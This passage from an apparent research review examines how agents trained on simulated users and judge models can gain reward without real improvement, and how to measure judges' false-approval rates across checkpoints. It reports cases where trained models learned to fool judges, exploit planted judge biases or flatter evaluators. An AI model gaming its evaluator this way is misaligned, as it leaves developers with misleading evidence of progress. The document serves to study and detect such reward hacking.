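A 20-point rise in reward therefore produced no improvement that people could detect, while a similar rise with a more realistic simulator produced one. Since the interval for the first comparison reaches almost 55%, a small improvement is possible. On WildBench, with a different set of judge models, the assistant trained with the plain role-player beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time.

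The study shows that a developer can't take a higher reward as evidence that people will like the assistant better. It used the same judges for every assistant but never compared them with people on the same conversations, so it can't show how often the judges agreed with people before training or whether their false-approval rate rose.

### Unrealistic users or mistaken judges?

Suh and colleagues attribute the failure to the role-player's unrealistically clear and cooperative messages, which give the assistant little practice with users who are vague, change direction or leave things out. In support of this, they found that when they tested assistants with the fine-tuned simulator, the one trained with a role-player fell further behind as the conversation went on. The gap stayed about the same when they tested the same assistants with the role-player.

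Unrealistic users seem to be only part of the explanation, though. Even when the fine-tuned simulators played the users, the judges scored the assistant trained with the plain role-player about 12 points higher than the untrained one. If those simulators resemble real users, people should have noticed some of that improvement. The judges may have overrated something the assistant learned in training.

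In their comments, some participants liked this assistant's thorough answers and complete drafts, but others found its writing stiff and too full of bullet points. Judge models are known to favour long answers, so they may have rewarded thoroughness more than people did. The difference in tasks could also matter, since the participants did only writing tasks, while the judges scored conversations on all kinds of subjects.

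Using writing tasks probably made the simulators' effects on the assistants easier to see. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator had its largest lead over the one trained with the plain role-player in creative writing, where it met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements. In maths and programming, the difference was not statistically significant. When a task has a correct answer, success may depend more on the assistant's ability to solve the problem than on how it deals with the user, so these results may not carry over to an agent that has to issue a refund or change a booking.

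Using a larger and newer model, Qwen3-32B, to role-play users with a persona didn't solve the problem either. The share of WildBench requirements met rose only from 57.7% to 59.2%, which could be due to chance. Fine-tuning larger models on real users' messages helped more. The share was 60.7% with a 7-billion-parameter simulator and 64.8% with a 32-billion-parameter one.

But even a fine-tuned simulator can become less realistic as the assistant is trained, although the simulator itself doesn't change. It learned how people respond to the assistants in its data, mainly GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The new assistant may take conversations in directions that those assistants never did, where the simulator has no examples to learn from and may reply differently from a person. Suh and colleagues warn that the assistant could learn to exploit such mistakes.

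### When the improvement carries over to other simulators

Testing a trained agent with simulators that weren't used in its training costs much less than a study with people. In a newer example, *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained agents with either GPT-5.5 or their own model, MIMESIS-9B, as the simulated user. MIMESIS-9B had been trained on human conversations. They then tested the agents with nine other simulators in eight environments.

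The agent trained with GPT-5.5 scored 26.1 on average, and the one trained with MIMESIS-9B scored 29.5. The second agent scored 1.5 to 4.6 points higher with each of the nine simulators, so it evidently learned something more general than how to deal with MIMESIS-9B.

A third version of the agent also learned from feedback based on the output of the simulator, MIMESIS-9B, which writes private thoughts before each message. A coaching model used the thoughts and the message to write a short note on how the agent could have done better, and training favoured the parts of the agent's answer that fitted the note. This agent averaged 31.1, and its score was again higher with all nine simulators. The main reward still came from the task, which limits how far the agent could gain by getting good feedback without doing the task.

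However, all nine test users were language models. In Suh and colleagues' study, the assistant trained with the plain role-player also beat the untrained one with every simulator, including four not used in its training, yet people had no preference between the two. Simulators and judge models can fail to detect the same problems. A drop in an agent's score with unfamiliar simulators is a useful warning, but a stable score is much weaker evidence that people would see an improvement.

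When comparing two trained assistants, the cross-simulator test favoured the one that people later preferred, and it did so with both fine-tuned simulators. As in SOTOPIA, the judges identified the better training method more reliably than they measured how much either method had improved the agent.

Training an agent on approval can also change how often people misjudge its work, because the agent may learn to fail in ways that people overlook too. A simulator could then keep agreeing with people while both approve a growing share of the failures.

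## How can the error rates be checked during training?

A developer can check whether a simulator has begun to approve more failures by having people label some of the agent's conversations at each checkpoint (each saved version of the agent). The main difficulty is the number of labels needed, because the false-approval rate is calculated only from failures and a good agent rarely fails.

### Labelling conversations from each checkpoint

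A workable procedure has four steps:

1. Run each checkpoint on the same set of tasks and record the simulator's verdict on every new conversation.
2. Draw a random sample that includes both approved and rejected conversations.
3. Have people label each one a success or a failure without seeing the verdict.
4. Report the false-approval rate and the false-rejection rate separately, each with a 95% interval.

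The sample needs both kinds of conversation because the false-approval rate covers all failures, including those that the simulator rejected.

Labellers who see a model's verdict tend to move towards it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports this weakness in its own labels, which were collected on a form that displayed the judge model's answer. Hiding which checkpoint a conversation came from is also sensible, since labellers may expect later versions to be better.

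Labellers should, however, see the customer's goal, the tool calls and the final records, or the trained agent could fool them as well.

The labels must also stay out of training. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) uses an answer key withheld from both the model and its judge. At each stage of training, it compares the share of answers the judge accepts with the share that are correct, and tracks how often the judge accepts wrong answers.

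*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, recommends reporting both error rates on the trained model's own outputs at the start and end of training. Two measurements can show that the error rates changed but not when, and they can change quickly. In one run the survey describes, the model was rewarded for agreeing with its own most common answer. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 training steps, while the reward kept rising. In another study, models took between 68 and 478 steps to begin exploiting biases that researchers had planted in a judge. Neither example involved a customer-service agent, so it is unknown how often to check one, but checking only at the end could be far too late.

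### Correcting the approval share

A developer who knows both error rates can estimate the true success rate from the simulator's verdicts. The average reward $\bar{r}$ is simply the share of conversations that the simulator approves. Solving the earlier reward equation for the success rate $s$ gives

$$s = \frac{\bar{r} - f}{1 - f - m}$$

where $f$ is the false-approval rate and $m$ the false-rejection rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judge models.

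In the earlier example, training moved the agent from careful work (manner A) to confident claims without checking (manner B). The correction then gives:

| | Approval share | Error rates used ($f$, $m$) | Corrected success rate | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69% | 20%, 10% | 70% | 70% |
| After training, old error rates | 82.5% | 20%, 10% | 89% | 50% |
| After training, fresh error rates | 82.5% | 70%, 5% | 50% | 50% |

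Correcting with the old error rates gives a figure further from the truth than the uncorrected 82.5%. Lee and colleagues state that the correction assumes the judge's error rates on successes and on failures stay the same, and here they don't. The correction still works if only the success rate changes. If training had only raised manner A's success rate to 85%, the approval share would have been 79.5%, and correcting it with the old error rates would have given the true 85%.

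*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the same failure with real models. It compares Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, where Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval entirely below zero. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen.

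A shared correction can still be wrong even if a test finds no clear difference in error rates. On maths questions, Fiedler found no clear difference in the judge's accuracy on the two models, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two were practically equal. These were separate models, not checkpoints of one, but a developer who reuses old error rates on a new checkpoint also assumes that the rates are the same for both.

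Fresh error rates remove the bias, but the result can be very imprecise. If $n$ is the number of conversations with a verdict, and people have labelled $n_F$ failures and $n_S$ successes, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{\bar{r}(1-\bar{r})/n + (1-s)^2 f(1-f)/n_F + s^2 m(1-m)/n_S}{(1-f-m)^2}$$

The denominator shrinks as the simulator gets worse, so the margin of error grows. With many simulator verdicts, plus 100 labelled failures and 100 labelled successes, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points for manner A and 20 points for manner B. For B, counting the successes in 200 randomly chosen, labelled conversations would give a margin of about 7 points without using the simulator.

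Lee and colleagues show that, if the two error rates are equal, the correction beats such a count only if both are below about 15%, even in the most favourable case. None of the seven judge models they tested on people's preferences between chatbots was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

Very small samples can produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* applied the correction to four models' recommendations from a film catalogue, and three of the corrected rates were below zero. One of the error rates was estimated from only 3 labelled items.

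A developer who already labels a random sample at every checkpoint can easily get the success rate from those labels, so the main reason to calculate the error rates is to find out whether the reward still favours success.

### How many conversations to label

Suppose the simulator approves 20 of 100 failures at one checkpoint and 30 of 100 at a later one. The 95% intervals are about 13% to 29% and 22% to 40%, so the rise could be due to chance. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of failures needed at each checkpoint:

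$$n_F = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[f_1(1-f_1) + f_2(1-f_2)]}{(f_2 - f_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real change. By this formula, detecting a rise from 20% to 30% requires about 290 failures per checkpoint. If the agent fails one time in ten, people have to label about 2,900 conversations at each checkpoint to find that many.

Larger changes are much easier to detect. Finding the jump from 20% to 70% in the two-manners example would take only about 15 failures per checkpoint, or 30 labelled conversations if the agent fails half the time. Frequent small random samples are therefore worth labelling even if the developer can't collect thousands of labels. But repeated tests produce more false alarms. If nothing has changed, comparing ten later checkpoints with the first at the 5% level gives up to a 40% chance of at least one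 false alarm.

Labelling more of the conversations that probably failed can reduce the number of labels needed. But labelling extra simulator rejections doesn't help much, even though failures are more common among them. Suppose the agent fails in 1,000 of 10,000 conversations, and the simulator has its original error rates of 20% and 10%. Labelling 500 rejections and 500 approvals would turn up about 235 failures among the rejections and only 12 among the approvals. Those 12 largely determine the precision of the estimate of the 20% rate, which is slightly less precise than an estimate from 1,000 conversations chosen at random.

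The suspicion has to come from something other than the verdict, such as a program that compares the agent's claims with its tool calls. Suppose such a program is exactly as accurate as the simulator, flagging 80% of failures and 10% of successes, but makes its mistakes independently:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,700 | 8,300 |
| Failures among them | 800 | 200 |
| Conversations that people label | 850 | 900 |
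| Failures they find, on average | 400 | 22 |
| Weight of each labelled conversation | 2.0 | 9.2 |

To estimate the false-approval rate, the developer weights each labelled conversation by the number of conversations it represents. For example, if 850 of the 1,700 conversations in a group are labelled, each has a weight of 2. The developer then divides the total weight of the approved failures by the total weight of all the failures. These 1,750 labels estimate the rate about as precisely as 2,900 labels on randomly chosen conversations would.

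The weights matter because the program and the simulator may miss the same failures. If the simulator approves 15% of the flagged failures and 40% of the others, its actual false-approval rate is 20%, but the unweighted sample would give about 16%. The saving is also smaller in this case, because the same precision takes roughly 2,200 labels.

A poor screen saves almost nothing. Bodhwani and colleagues tested a signal that needs no extra work to collect, whether the conversation ended normally. It caught agents whose replies or number of steps they had deliberately limited, but 96.5% of the 1,485 failures among their 25 ordinary agents ended normally. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) recommends a related design in which a model rates every case and people rate a sample, with more of the human ratings going to the kinds of cases where the model predicts human ratings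 badly.

### Attempts to need fewer human labels

Bodhwani and colleagues tried to correct their judge model instead of repeatedly checking it. They used human ratings to reweight its scores by the simulated customer's personality. This raised the correlation with the automatic reward from 0.71 to 0.80 on the data used for the adjustment, but the correlation fell to 0.68 when they tested on each personality after leaving it out of the adjustment. A combination of four judges also did worse than the best single judge on agents left out of the fitting. Because the reweighting failed on unfamiliar personalities, it is unlikely to keep working when training changes the agent's behaviour.

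The judge's error rate fell to 14.8% when it could skip pairs of agents that were too close to call, but skipping may have helped less than this suggests. The figure matches 4 errors in 27 pairs, which has a 95% interval of about 6% to 32% even if the pairs are treated as independent. The judge would also probably skip many comparisons between successive checkpoints, since these are often close in quality.

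Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that developers should check the judge against a reliable reward, then trust it until the judge or simulator changes, the agents under comparison shift, or they have to choose between nearly equal candidates. This suits a company that releases a new agent occasionally. During training, the agent changes at every step, so a developer following this advice would have to repeat the check at every step, and would need to check on a schedule instead.

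Zhou and colleagues recommend a smaller human trial to check whether the ranking of agents and the main conclusions still hold. Such a trial can also catch errors that labels on simulated conversations can't. Using it to measure progress would be expensive, because detecting a rise in the success rate from 64% to 74% would take about 330 human conversations per checkpoint. It seems more realistic to run a trial at the start and end of training and label simulated conversations in between.

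Another approach combines a few human ratings with many predictions. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, call their version PULSE. They collected 36,000 sessions from 15,000 users of OpenHands, a coding agent, and asked for a rating of one to five stars each time the agent finished a piece of work. Users rated only about 5% of sessions, 1,747 in all. The researchers trained a model to predict the ratings from 15 features, such as the user's tone and whether the agent had pushed its code to the shared repository. They then estimated average satisfaction as

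$$\hat{\mu} = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(\bar{g}_{\text{unrated}} - \bar{g}_{\text{rated}})$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the average human rating, and the two $\bar{g}$ terms are the average predictions for unrated and rated sessions. If the predictions are always half a star too high, the error cancels. The weight $\lambda$ is larger when the predictions follow the human ratings more closely.

When Chen and colleagues compared versions of the agent, PULSE narrowed the intervals by 39.5% on average. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet against Claude Sonnet 4, the interval for the difference in satisfaction was −4% to 12% without PULSE and 2% to 8% with it.

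That is more than the accuracy of the predictions can explain. With the best weight and unlimited unrated sessions, the method multiplies the width of an interval by $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where ρ is the correlation between predictions and ratings. Chen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.29, which allows a reduction of only about 4%. A reduction of 40% would need a correlation of about 0.8. One possible explanation for the difference is that the model had learned from the sessions it was predicting, which would make it match them unusually well and make the intervals too narrow.

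The method also assumes that rated and unrated sessions are alike. In the OpenHands data, users who gave ratings had sent more messages. A developer can avoid this problem by picking conversations at random for labelling.

The same formula works with success labels and the simulator's verdicts. It uses labels from the checkpoint it measures, so a change in the simulator's error rates doesn't bias it the way old error rates bias the earlier correction. However, the change does reduce the number of labels saved. In the two-manners example, the verdicts would cut the labels needed to measure the success rate by up to 48% before training, but by only 11% afterwards.

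None of these studies tracked an agent as it was being trained. Bodhwani and colleagues tested their remedies on fixed agents, Zhou and colleagues had people talk to a single fixed agent, and Chen and colleagues compared finished versions of a deployed agent.

### Checks on models in training

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* followed a model through training, but with an answer key instead of people. *PROBE* (2026) also tracked a judge across checkpoints. It trained a model to get tool-using agents to break rules, and a judge model supplied part of the reward. The model earned that part when the judge reported a violation, so a false report had the same effect as a false approval.

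In one training run, the judge's reports that an agent had changed a record without asking for confirmation rose from 133 to 302. A program that looked for the same fault confirmed none of them. People labelled 207 cases and found violations in 20%, while the judge reported them in 77%. Going by the counts, the judge reported a violation in 121 of the 165 cases where people found none, or 73%. These labels pool four policies, so they show the judge was unreliable but don't show whether it got worse during training.

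An automatic test like the one in *PROBE* costs almost nothing to repeat. A developer could include some tasks with a database check in every training run and, at each checkpoint, compare the simulator's verdicts with the database results. People would still have to label the other tasks, where the simulator may make different mistakes.

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) used a safety judge as the reward and had people audit responses from late in training. Of the flagged responses that the judge had passed, people found 13.3% harmful. Other judge models, including the most advanced, caught at most one of the 10 harmful responses people had identified. The 13.3% is the share of audited approvals that were wrong, not a false-approval rate, because the audit covered only a selected group of passes.

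A stronger judge model is therefore a risky substitute for people. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models on the verdicts of small judges and scored the trained models with a larger judge, gpt-oss-120b. When the small judges reasoned before answering, the larger judge's scores rose too, slowly at first and much faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps. Gupta and Joshi report that the trained models had learned to fool the larger judge as well, so its rising scores were not evidence of real progress.

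Gupta and Joshi searched for work published up to September 2026 and found no training studies of automatic checks on agents that carry out tasks. The full procedure, which measures both error rates against people's judgments at successive checkpoints, therefore still needs to be tested on an agent that learns from simulated users' verdicts.
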